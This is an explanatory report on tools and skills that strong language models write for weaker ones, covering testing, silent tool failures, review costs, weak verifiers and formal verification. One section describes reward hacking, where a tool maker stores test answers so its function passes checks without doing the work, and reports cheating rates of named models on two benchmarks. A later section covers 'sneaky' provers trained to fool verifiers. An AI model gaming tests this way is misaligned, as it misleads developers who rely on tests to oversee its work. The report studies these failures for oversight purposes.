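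Schmid and McDonald tested the skill on 117 requests for code and counted an answer as a failure if it used an old package. Without the skill, Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.0 Flash each passed only 6.8% of the requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28%. With the skill, the Gemini 3 models did very well, and 3.1 Pro passed at least 95% in every category. The older 2.5 models improved far less. They conclude that skills "need reasoning".

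Reasoning is a plausible cause, but the generations differ in other ways, including how well they call tools. In this test, the model had to call one tool to open the skill and another to fetch documentation, so the older models may have failed before they read any instructions. Size seems to have mattered less than generation, since the lighter Gemini 3.0 Flash was among the models that did well. The test checked only which package the code used, so a program could pass and still not work.

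Among the open models tested with Hugging Face's skill for graphics-chip programs, Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking became more accurate and used fewer tokens. For OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, Hugging Face suggests generating a new version of the skill, and it warns that a basic skill could make a model less accurate. Hugging Face's own results with Claude Opus 4.5 contradict its claim that skills that work on weaker models "will definitely work on stronger ones". The Qwen-3.5-4B spreadsheet skills also contradict it, because they made Gemini-3.5-Flash perform worse.

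Stronger models often get more out of the same good skill. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the larger a Qwen model was, the more it gained from Qwen-3.6-27B's spreadsheet skills. Huang and colleagues found that on household chores, GPT-5.4 gained from all five writers' skills, while three weaker models did worse with them on average. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained less than average in SkillsBench, probably because they could already do more of the work without skills. The biggest gains may go to models that lack the knowledge in a skill but can act on it.

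### Missing steps and missing ability

Lan and colleagues distinguish between a weak model that fails because it leaves out a step it could perform and one that fails because it cannot perform the step. Adding an instruction to the skill can help only in the first case.

GPT-4.1-mini seems to lack the ability needed for the Treasury questions. It answered 17.1% correctly with no skill and 18.6% with the adapted skill, a difference of one question. GPT-5.4 scored 57.1% with the original skill. To answer, a model has to find the right table in a long, messy document before it calculates anything, and an instruction to find that table helps little if the model tries and picks the wrong one. Most of GPT-4.1-mini's errors were too large to be rounding slips. Even if answers within 5% of the correct number counted as right, it would have scored only 28.6%.

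The smallest models can fail whatever form the help takes. In Feng and colleagues' tests on AppWorld, Qwen3-4B passed at most 1.4% of tasks, whether the skills were written as text or code and whether they covered whole tasks or subtasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 68% without skills and 77.5% with functions for subtasks.

A developer can find out which problem a model has by spelling out the missing step and running the model again. If the model performs the step and passes, the tool was incomplete. If it ignores the instruction, as GPT-4.1-mini did at first when told to check its spreadsheets, firmer or more specific wording may work. If it follows the instruction but still gets the step wrong, the developer needs to write a function for that step or send the case to a stronger model.

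A function can completely replace some abilities, as the remainder function replaced arithmetic in the LATM tests. Reading the request is harder to replace. A script can reopen a workbook and print the edited cells every time, so a weak model can't forget to, but the model still has to judge whether the numbers are what the user asked for.

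## How are tools tested, and what happens when a faulty one gets through?

If a model answers 1,000 requests itself and has a 10% chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others, it will make about 100 mistakes, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. A tool that has a 10% chance of getting every case wrong, and otherwise gets every case right, also averages 100 mistakes, but it will make either 1,000 or none.

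Most faulty tools fall between these extremes: they work on ordinary inputs but fail every time on a particular kind. The LATM meeting function, for example, would miss a free period from 23:00 to 00:30, because it would place the end of the period before its start. This never came up in the experiment because all the calendars ran from 8:00 to 18:00.

If a model's errors are independent, asking it three times and taking the majority answer cuts a 10% error rate to 2.8%. This doesn't help with a faulty function, which gives the same wrong answer all three times. But a consistent fault is easier to find and correct. Checking any one answer exposes a tool that is always wrong, and one repair fixes every later case.

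### How many tests are enough?

If a fault affects a share p of inputs, the chance that it escapes n randomly chosen tests is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of inputs affected | Escapes 3 tests | Escapes 16 tests | Escapes 100 tests | Escapes 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 73% | 19% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 97% | 85% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

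LATM used three tests per tool, so it would usually have missed a fault that affects one input in ten. The 16 questions in SMITH's training would catch that fault about four times in five. To be 95% sure of catching it, a developer needs 29 tests, or 299 if the fault affects only 1% of inputs. In general, a developer needs about 3/p tests to be 95% sure of catching a fault that affects a fraction p of inputs.

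Rare faults are hard to catch but do less damage on average. A fault that affects 1% of cases produces about ten wrong answers in 1,000, which may be fewer than the strong model would produce. Over a million cases, it produces about 10,000 wrong answers, so a tool needs more testing the more people use it.

### Tests that are too much alike

The formula assumes that the tests come from the same mix of inputs as the later requests. LATM's word-sorting tool shows what can happen when they don't. The function Cai and colleagues print is a single call to Python's built-in `sorted`. Python orders text by each character's numeric code, and every unaccented capital letter has a lower code than every lowercase one. B is 66 and a is 97, so the function puts "Banana" before "apple".

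The sample question that comes with the tool has fourteen words, all in lower case, including the surname "dutton". With this function, GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted 98.3% of the test lists correctly. Testing more lower-case lists would not have revealed the fault, but a list containing a capital letter could have. Telling Python to ignore case solves that problem, although "éclair" would still come after "zebra".

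A developer needs random tests drawn from real requests to estimate how often a tool fails, and tests of unusual inputs, such as capital letters, accents, empty lists or times around midnight, to find faults that the random tests would probably miss. SMITH automates the second kind by making a tool from easy examples and testing it on hard ones, but this only works if someone has already ranked the questions by difficulty.

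### Who writes the tests?

In LATM, GPT-4 wrote the test code, but the correct answers came from the dataset. A tool maker that also has to supply the answers can repeat the same error in the tool and its test. If it treats alphabetical order as Python's default string order, which puts capitals before lowercase letters, it will write a test that expects "Banana" before "apple", and the faulty function will pass.

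A separate verifier reduces this problem. In *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote skills for 85 SkillsBench tasks. A second session of the same model received the task, its input files and the skill's output, but not the skill itself or the writer's reasoning. The second session wrote its own tests, and when one failed, it sent the writer a diagnosis and suggested changes.

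When all the verifier's tests passed, the system ran SkillsBench's hidden tests, which reported only success or failure. After a failure, the verifier wrote stricter tests, and the cycle continued for up to five rounds of hidden tests.

| Claude Opus 4.6 on SkillsBench | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No skill | 30.6% |
| Skills that the writer tested itself | 34.1% |
| Skills written by people | 53.5% |
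| Full CoEvoSkills method | 71.1% |
| Same method without the verifier | 41.1% |
| Background documents only, no skill | 42.4% |

Besides the verifier, the full method had two advantages over self-testing. It started with background documents, which alone raised the score by about 12 points, and it received pass-or-fail results from the hidden tests. The version without the verifier kept both, so it is the fairer comparison. It scored 30 points lower than the full method and no better than an agent that only read the documents, so knowing that something was wrong helped little without a diagnosis of what it was. Zhang, Fan and colleagues ran that version only once, but a 30-point gap is too large to be noise.

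The final score comes from the same tasks and hidden tests that guided the repairs. It shows that a verifier can help a model fix a skill for a given task, but not that the finished skill works on other tasks of the same kind.

The verifier's approval was also unreliable. The system ran the hidden tests only after the verifier approved a skill, and it ran them an average of 2.4 times per task, or about 204 times in total. Since 75 of the 85 skills eventually passed, about 129 of those runs must have failed, so roughly 63% of the verifier's approvals were wrong.

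For example, in one task the skill had to use regular dips in a star's brightness to find how many days a planet takes to orbit it, to five decimal places.

| Round | Verifier's tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 15 | Not run | The skill had bugs |
| 2 | 15 of 15 | Not run | The writer had not finished a required checklist |
| 3 | 15 of 15 | 3 of 4 | The period was not precise enough |
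| 4 | 20 of 20 | 3 of 4 | A check for half or double the true period failed |
| 5 | 19 of 22 | Not run | The verifier rejected the result |
| 6 | 22 of 22 | 4 of 4 | The skill passed |

In round 3, the verifier accepted any period within 1% of its own estimate. That standard was loose enough to pass bad work, because 1% of this planet's period of about 3.24 days is 47 minutes, and the hidden test required accuracy to about a second. In round 5, the verifier wrongly counted the skill's answer of 3.24156 days as a mistake because its own, less accurate method gave 3.24158.

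### Testing in stages

Trooskens and colleagues, who turned 400 function-calling tasks into fixed programs, put every program through four stages of checks before use:

- Security scanners look for dangerous code, such as code that lets an outsider run commands.
- Syntax and type checkers look for badly formed code.
- A test run in an isolated environment shows whether the program finishes, handles errors and returns output in the right format.
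- An accuracy check compares the output with known answers.

Every program passed the syntax check and the test run on the first attempt. The accuracy check then rejected 16 of them, or 4%, for returning wrong values. A developer who checked only that the code ran would have put those 16 into use. Trooskens and colleagues report that the other 384 were 100% reliable, but this is to be expected, because those programs had just passed the same comparison with known answers.

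The security check was less complete. In a separate test, it caught 15 of 20 vulnerable programs and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless ones. With so few samples, the true detection rate could be from about 53% to 89%. Such scanners look for known patterns, so a program that passes may still be unsafe.

If a program fails a stage, the system writes a new version with the error message in the prompt. This is useful but gives faulty programs more chances to pass. If each faulty version has a 5% chance of passing a weak set of tests by luck, the chance that at least one passes in ten independent attempts is 40%. Keeping some tests out of the repair cycle and using them only once, at the end, avoids this problem.

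### Passing the tests without doing the job

A tool maker that can see the test questions can also pass the tests by writing a function that stores their answers and does nothing useful with any other input. GPT-3.5 Turbo's failed tools in 2023 worked only on the examples it had seen, probably because it could not find the general method. A stronger model may store the answers even when it could write the general method.

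Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking. Gray Swan, a security startup, began publishing measurements of it in December 2026. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan thinks models often learn this in training, when they are rewarded for passing a check whether or not they did the work. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

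A second benchmark found equally wide differences between models but higher rates of cheating. In CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time and Grok 78% (IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*). The rates depend heavily on the scenarios, so neither benchmark predicts how often a model would cheat when making tools. But the differences suggest that the choice of tool maker matters in a way ordinary accuracy scores don't show. A developer can reduce the risk by hiding the final tests from the tool maker and checking the tool's code for stored answers.

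### Do tool users notice wrong results?

Once a faulty tool is in use, the model that calls it may still catch the error. In an early test of this, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with a calculator result that had a wrong digit, the wrong magnitude or the wrong sign. The models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy was up to 47% lower than without a calculator.

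When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a short warning that the tool could give incorrect answers and asked it to verify the output, its accuracy with step-by-step reasoning rose from 46% to 81%. GPT-4's rose from 86% to 89%. But these models could do the sums themselves. People usually make tools for work that the model using them cannot do reliably, so that model is less likely to recognise a wrong answer.

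Later experiments tested agents in the middle of longer tasks. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) ran six models on 24 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, and introduced one fault into most runs. Some faults produced an error message, for example because a tool was missing. Others made the tool return a believable but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item.

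The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a silent error. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable runs where nothing was wrong, so the 58.8% overstates how well they recognised silent errors. Models with extra reasoning noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts.

Kraishan also tried telling the agents to check briefly whether each result was what they expected. This made no detectable difference on the two Claude Haiku 4.5 models he tested this way. The agents had to follow a plan at the same time, whereas the models in the calculator test only had to judge one result. The type of warning may also matter, since Sun and colleagues told the models outright that the tool could be wrong.

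*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used errors that are harder to spot. In one example, a customer mostly watches videos about local football, and one of them mentions a blockchain-based token for fans. After an update, the tool that describes customers' interests returns "blockchain" instead of "local sports". The answer has the right format and would be reasonable for a different customer.

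The test covers 167 such points in nine e-commerce procedures. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, continued each procedure from the same point in three versions.

| What the tool returned | Tasks completed, range over ten models |
|---|---|
| The correct value | 72–83% |
| An obvious failure | 51–56% |
| A believable wrong value | 28–40% |

The models recognised a silent error and tried to address it in only 21% to 34% of runs. This is a stricter measure than Kraishan's, which may explain part of the difference. Wrong categories were the hardest to spot, and the models noticed about one in ten of them, compared with one in three wrong numbers. A model can tell that a category such as "blockchain" is wrong only by comparing it with the customer's viewing history.

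Models that noticed an error completed 66% of tasks when they called the tool again and 39% when they did not. Some called it again and got the right value, but then replaced it with a guess. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also had three models judge every tool result before using it. The models noticed more errors and repeated more calls, but completed only slightly more tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more than before.

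Even these results are too optimistic for a faulty function, because in RITE, calling the original tool again with the same inputs always returned the correct value, while a function with a bug would return the same wrong value every time. *ToolMaze*, the benchmark in *When Tools Fail* (2026), includes both temporary and permanent faults, and agents recovered 37% less often from silent faults than from explicit errors. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) proposes that the software around the agent check a suspicious result again and then warn the agent. Repeating the call can clear up a temporary fault, but with a permanent one the agent also needs another source for the answer.

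### How working tools go wrong

A tool can pass every test and fail later because something around it changes. A website may rename a button, a supplier may redesign its invoices, or a new version of a software package may drop a function. Zhou and colleagues count versioning, testing and keeping up with other software as ongoing work for any skill that contains code. If each tool in a library of 100 has a 2% chance of breaking in any month, about 22 will break within a year.

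Some of these failures are easy to detect because they produce an error message. In Kraishan's tests, agents noticed a missing tool or a renamed input 91% of the time, but they did not always complete the task after noticing. A missing tool lowered the share of runs that ended in the expected state from 63% to 40%.

Other changes produce no error. A price column may start to include tax, or a supplier may switch from pounds to kilograms. The function still finds a number in the right place and returns it. A model that reads the whole document each time might notice the new heading, but a function that reads only the number cannot. Tests written before the change cannot reveal this disadvantage of tools.

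The fault may also lie between the tool and the model, where testing the tool by itself would miss it. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools, traces silent failures along the whole chain from the agent through the connecting code to the underlying service. Partial results are a particular problem because later steps can use them as if they were complete.

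### Making faults visible

A tool maker can write functions that stop when something looks wrong, but the logical deduction function in LATM returns the first order that meets all the conditions, even if others do too. In the five-books puzzle, if the tool user leaves out the clue about the green book, five orders fit the remaining conditions. The function returns the first one it finds, which has the brown book in third place, although the right answer is orange. A version that kept searching would find a second order and could report that a condition was probably missing.

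The caller also needs to be able to recognise an error message as an error. If LATM's bracket function receives a space, it returns the words "Invalid character" as if they were an ordinary answer. A language model would probably recognise the error, but a program that appends the answer to the sequence would append those words.

Range checks can catch some wrong values. In an example by Trooskens and colleagues, a model extracts medical details from a patient's notes, and fixed code then decides whether an insurer should cover a drug. If the extracted A1C, a measure of blood sugar, is not between 3 and 20, the case goes to a person. This check would catch a 7.5 extracted as 75, but not one extracted as 5.7, which is within the range.

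*Outcome Monitors* (2026) measured this limit with faults copied from real incidents. Automatic checks caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, such as numbers and required fields, but only 6 of 27 that changed the content of believable text. Wrong values spread to later steps in about a fifth of the runs where the researchers could trace them. About two thirds of the runs where they spread still passed the task's own test, so a completed task is poor evidence that the tools worked.

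### Checking samples and repairing the tool

To catch faults that these checks miss, a developer can have the strong model redo a random share c of the cases and compare the answers. If the strong model is right, each wrong answer from the tool has a chance c of exposing the fault, so the tool will give 1/c wrong answers on average by the time the fault is found. With 2% sampling, that is 50 wrong answers, whether the fault affects every input or one in a hundred. Finding the rarer fault takes about 5,000 cases instead of 50.

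Checking a 2% sample of cases on Claude Fable 5.2, at the earlier price of 1.6 cents each, adds 0.03 cents per case, slightly less than the tool user costs. The best share to check depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose a new fault appears once every 10,000 cases and each wrong answer costs $1. Checking a share c then costs 1.6c cents per case, and undetected errors cost 0.01/c cents per case. The total is lowest when c is about 8%, at roughly 0.25 cents per case, still far below the 1.6 cents for running every case on Claude Fable 5.2.

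The calculation assumes that the strong model is right. GPT-4 alone got 44.4% of the meeting questions wrong, so nearly half of its checks would have flagged a correct function as faulty. On such tasks, a second function by a different maker, or a person, is a better check. Two makers can still make the same mistake, and a second model might well have used `sorted` too.

When a check finds a fault, the system can send the affected requests to a strong model until someone repairs the tool, much as Malik's system at Microsoft falls back on a model. LATM has no such fallback when a tool gives bad results, and Cai and colleagues leave improving existing tools to future work.

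The case that exposed the fault should become a permanent test, and the repaired tool should also pass all the old tests, since a repair can break something that used to work. If the system has saved its past inputs, it can run the new version on all of them and list every answer that changes. This finds most of the wrong answers with very little effort. If a model had instead produced 1,000 answers without a tool and made 100 scattered mistakes, finding them would mean checking all 1,000. Correcting an answer does not, however, undo a payment already sent or a meeting already missed.

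## Does the division make a strong model's work easier to check?

If a strong model writes one function to handle 1,000 requests, a person can check that function instead of reading 1,000 separate answers. This is the main reason to expect tool making to help with oversight, and it is a good one when the function is short and there are tests with known answers. It is much weaker for written skills, because their effect depends on the model that reads them.

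### One text instead of a thousand answers

A developer can read a tool, test it, compare it with the previous version and refuse to install it before anyone relies on it. The strong model is not involved once the tool is in use, so a new release of that model cannot change the results. If a result is wrong, the developer can run the same version of the tool on the same input to see why. That is harder when the strong model answers each request itself, because it may give a different answer to the same question next time.

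Written skills can also be short enough to read. Yang and colleagues report that the skills in six case studies of SkillOpt had a median length of about 920 tokens, or a page or two, and were each built from one to four accepted edits. On questions about office documents, a single edit raised the score by 39 points. A reviewer could read such an edit in a minute or two but probably wouldn't guess how much difference it would make.

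Reviewers who approve a tool still need to check some of the calls to it, because a weaker model can get a wrong answer by calling the tool incorrectly or misreading its result. GPT-3.5 Turbo did this on a fifth of LATM's logical deduction puzzles.

### Adding the cost of review

If reviewing a tool costs V, the break-even count becomes

n = (M + V) / (s − u).

In the earlier example at late-2026 prices, making a tool costs 25 cents and each use saves a little under 1.6 cents. The model review costs below are averages from *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), in which Claude models reviewed changes to Django, a Python framework for building websites.

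| Reviewer | Cost of one review | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 17th case |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high effort | 0.8 cents | 17th case |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 9.5 cents | 23rd case |
| Programmer, half an hour at $80 an hour | $40 | about 2,600 cases |

Human review looks very expensive here, but the table assumes that nobody would have checked the strong model's own answers. Suppose a person would have checked each one at a cost of v, and does not check the tool's answers. Then

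n = (M + V) / (s + v − u).

At $80 an hour, 30 seconds of checking costs 67 cents. If a person would have checked every one of the strong model's answers, the reviewed tool pays for itself after about 60 cases. If they would have checked only one in 20, it takes about 820 cases. If people check the tool's answers as often as they would have checked the strong model's, v drops out of the calculation and the number of cases returns to 2,600. Most of the benefit of a human review therefore comes from letting people check fewer answers afterwards.

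Tools also add to the already large amount of code waiting for review. Shen and colleagues cite a study of 806 open-source projects that adopted the Cursor coding agent. The number of lines added rose by 281% in the first month, though the increase faded after two months. They also cite data from more than 10,000 developers, in which review time per change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

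Reviewing each tool once is a light burden only if people reuse the tools. In the desktop tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol ran only a quarter of its 776 program files more than once. At half an hour per file, reviewing them all would have taken 388 hours, or about two hours for each file that it ran again.

### How many mistakes do reviewers find?

A strong model's work would be easy to check if a review costing a few cents reliably found mistakes. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, three Claude models reviewed 90 changes to Django that AI agents had written. All 90 had passed the project's usual benchmark tests, but 55 failed stricter tests. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests, but could not see the stricter ones.

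| Reviewer at high effort | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45% | 6% | 12.0 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

At low effort, Opus accepted 67% of the wrong changes and Haiku accepted 78%. Whenever a model skipped its usual reasoning, it accepted the change. The true error rates may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked.

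A larger experiment gave worse results. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each judge 2,180 finished pieces of code. Half were wrong, and each wrong version had a correct counterpart by the same author for the same request. The models were right 53% of the time. The lenient ones, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

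Whoever wrote that code had already tested it and submitted it as finished, so the easiest mistakes to find were probably gone. The same is true of a tool maker's finished tool.

Reviewers look much better when asked to list possible bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Claude Opus 5 named the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, at about $3 per review. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much smaller model, did 78% as well at 21% of the cost.

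The benchmark takes half its bugs from those that human reviewers caught and half from those they missed, so the reviewers' 50% catch rate is a result of how the bugs were chosen. Together, the reviewers and Opus 5 found 82.1% of the bugs. The benchmark does not count false alarms, and including the right suspicion in a list of five is easier than deciding whether code is correct.

The same study gives a reason to expect tools to be easier to review than most code. The models found fewer bugs in large changes, and the odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the change itself as when it depended on code elsewhere or on how the program ran. A short function that depends on nothing else is therefore close to the easiest code to review. In two very large private codebases at one company, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the project, detection rates fell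 by as much as 25.5%.

There is less recent evidence on people. Yang, He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers found more minor problems, but they did not find a greater number of serious ones or save time. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes 2024 work on models trained to criticise code. The models caught more bugs than unaided people but also reported some that did not exist. A person working with the model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model alone.

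Even an unreliable reviewer can reduce the work for people. Of the 400 programs that Trooskens and colleagues generated, 16 returned wrong values. If Opus 5.5 reviewed all 400 at high effort and made mistakes at the same rates as on Django, it would reject about nine of the 16 and about 22 correct programs. A person would then examine about 31 programs instead of 400. But about seven faulty programs would go into use, whereas comparing outputs with known answers caught all 16.

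### Can a weaker model check a stronger one?

The model that uses a tool is usually weaker than the model that made it. Most current interfaces show the weaker model only a schema, so it can't check the code. Showing it the code might not help much, because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to see.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement, from mathematics. It had each of 15 models judge solutions written by all 15. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by the weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so the stronger model's errors did not simply come from harder problems. The weak models' wrong solutions often contained contradictions, while the strong models' wrong solutions followed consistently from one early mistake.

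When a strong model wrote the solutions, replacing the small Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the checker brought little extra benefit. These were solutions to exam-style questions. A model checking code has an advantage over one checking written solutions because it can run the code and look at the output.

A weaker reviewer can break working code if it is allowed to edit. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), GPT-5.5 revised programs by Claude Opus 4.7, the stronger programmer in that test. GPT-5.5 repaired 3 failing programs and broke 13 working ones. When Opus revised GPT-5.5's programs, it repaired 26 and broke 5. A tool user that finds a suspicious tool should therefore probably report it rather than rewrite it.

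Using a different model as the reviewer does not necessarily catch more errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work. A small model from another family found no more of them than the model that wrote the work did in a fresh session. One review by the writing model and one by another strong model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the writing model found 42.7%. But two reviews by the other strong model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from that model's ability rather than from using two different models.

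Stricter reviewers can also reject more correct work. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers rejected 85% of the wrong ones and 35% of the correct ones, while a reviewer from another model family rejected 56% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often reject correct code when they compare it with a written requirement, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

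Tests do not depend on the reviewer's ability in the same way. A weak model, or a program with no model at all, can run a function and compare the result with a known answer. Cuadron and Gupta's main experiment measured the benefit of such an outside check. They gave coding agents chains of 20 requests on the same project, each building on the code from the last. On average, agents completed 51% of the chains when left alone. They completed 59% when hidden tests told them that a request had failed, without further detail, and they had one chance to repair it.

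Uncaught mistakes made later work fail more often. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on the next request 96.5% of the time when the code had no earlier failures and 78.1% of the time when it had three or more, though requests that follow a failure also tend to be harder. Code that had passed the hidden tests was nearly as good a base as human-written code. Uncaught mistakes pose the same risk in a tool library where new functions call old ones, so the functions that others depend on deserve the most thorough tests.

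### Choosing between two skills by reading them

A skill has no output until a model uses it, so the obvious way to judge it is to read it. Huang and colleagues tested how well reading works on 151 pairs of skills. The skills in each pair came from different writers but served the same user model and the same kind of task. They had already measured how much each skill changed that model's score, and used only pairs in which the two effects differed by more than half a percentage point.

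GPT-5.4 then judged each pair of texts. It received a one-sentence description of the task and the two texts in random order, and had to choose the text that would lead to better performance. The final choice for each pair was the majority of nine votes.

| | Judge picked the more useful skill |
|---|---|
| All 151 pairs, no criteria | 46.4% |
| Pairs at least 5 points apart, no criteria | 15.8% |
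| All 151 pairs, three tested criteria | 73.8% |

Guessing on 151 pairs would usually give between 42% and 58%, so the judge's 46.4% is no better than chance. The 15.8% is more worrying because it means the judge usually picked the worse skill where the choice mattered most.

GPT-5.4 was one of the strongest models in the study, so weakness does not explain this, but its criteria for a good skill may. When Huang and colleagues asked it what makes a good skill, without showing it any results, it listed seven general qualities, including clarity, formatting and a neutral tone. A skill can have all of these and still leave out the one fact its user needs, such as the order in which to delete spreadsheet rows.

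To find better criteria, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare pairs of skills with large differences, knowing which skill in each pair had worked better. This produced seven candidate criteria, and they kept the three that most often favoured the more useful skill. The same three instructions also improved the work of skill writers: explain why failures happen, give specific steps and list actions to avoid.

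The better skill scored higher on any single criterion only about 65% of the time. Using all three criteria, the judge picked the better skill 73.8% of the time overall, and did so in most of the pairs that were at least five points apart.

The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because Huang and colleagues tested the criteria on the same collection of pairs they derived them from. But the writers' skills also improved, which suggests that the criteria capture something real. Even with the criteria, the judge was wrong about one pair in four, so its choices still need testing.

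The experiment shows that a skill's plausibility is a poor guide to its usefulness, at least for this judge. It did not test human readers or measure safety. "More useful" meant a higher score on a set of tasks, and a skill could raise that score while also containing instructions to delete a file or send data somewhere. Nobody asked the judge to look for such instructions, which may be easier to spot than a missing fact about spreadsheets.

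A specific question seems to help. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed their own programs, all of which had security flaws that a formal tool had proved. When the researchers asked about security vulnerabilities, the models flagged 70 of 89 programs. Since every program was vulnerable, the result does not show how often the models would have flagged a safe one.

### What a skill's text does not reveal

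A reviewer can predict what a function will do by following its code, but can't fully predict what a model will do by reading the skill it uses, because the model's behaviour also depends on habits it already had.

Huang and colleagues examined this in the spreadsheet tasks. With skills, GPT-5.4 more often calculated values in Python and wrote the results into the cells instead of writing formulas. It already knew how to do both, so the skill mainly changed which it chose. Without skills, Qwen3.5-9B loaded a whole sheet as a table and wrote it back. With them, it more often edited the workbook in place, which preserved the structure but took more steps, and it made more mistakes along the way. Neither model visibly called the skill when it made a difference, so a reader could not tell from a log of the model's actions which decisions came from the skill.

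Advice to preserve a workbook's structure helps only if the model can carry out the more complicated edits this requires. The advice looks harmless and would pass most reviews, but approval of a skill applies only to the model that developers tested it with. A company that switches to a cheaper model every few months therefore can't rely on one review for every later use.

### Training models to write for a weaker checker

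Researchers have also tried to make strong models' work easier to follow. For *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model at OpenAI on school maths problems. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, its solutions became so strange that people given 45 seconds to check each one had trouble telling whether it was correct.

They then trained two models against each other. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger one, the prover, earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, which made it harder to fool.

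Over the rounds, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, although no people took part in the training. They became worse at spotting the sneaky solutions, whose mistakes grew subtler, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human test had design flaws.

How well the method worked depended on the difference in size between the two models. It worked when the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth it became unstable, so there may be a limit to how much weaker the verifier can be. When the two models were equal, people found the prover's solutions hard to follow.

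Training the prover to write solutions that were easier to check made it less accurate. It got about 60% of problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. This loss is known as the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) avoided nearly all of it in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. The solver scored 57.0% and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, while their version of the 2024 method scored 22.3%. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the solutions easier to check.

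The same split would suit tool making. One model could write a working function, and another could rewrite it for a human reader. Developers could then run both versions on thousands of inputs to see whether they agree, which they can't do with an essay or a page of advice.

*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach for people who cannot read code. Its system translates a program into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, so that the description doesn't hide a mistake as a model's summary might. A language model then compares the description with the original request and highlights lines that may not match, and the user confirms or corrects those lines. Depending on the model and benchmark, this raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%.

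They also examined about 400 bugs in programs by Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. More than four in five were visible in the English description. Of those, 44% to 47% arose because the request left something unspecified and the model made a reasonable guess, such as dropping records that the user wanted to keep. A reviewer who checks only whether the code makes sense will miss these bugs.

### Proving that a tool meets its specification

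Formal verification avoids the problem of the weak reviewer. A developer states precisely what a function must do, and a program checks mathematically whether the code always does it. This program does not need to be as capable as the model that wrote the code, and the code's style doesn't affect its result. A proof can cover all inputs, not just the ones chosen for tests. Yuan and colleagues use bounded model checking, a more automatic method that covers every possible run of a program up to a set length and produces an example whenever the code breaks a rule.

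The specification for the meeting function could require it to return the earliest slot that has the requested length and is free in both calendars. That is easier to read than most code, and it stays the same if the tool maker later writes a faster version of the function. A person could approve the specification once and let a program check every new version against it.

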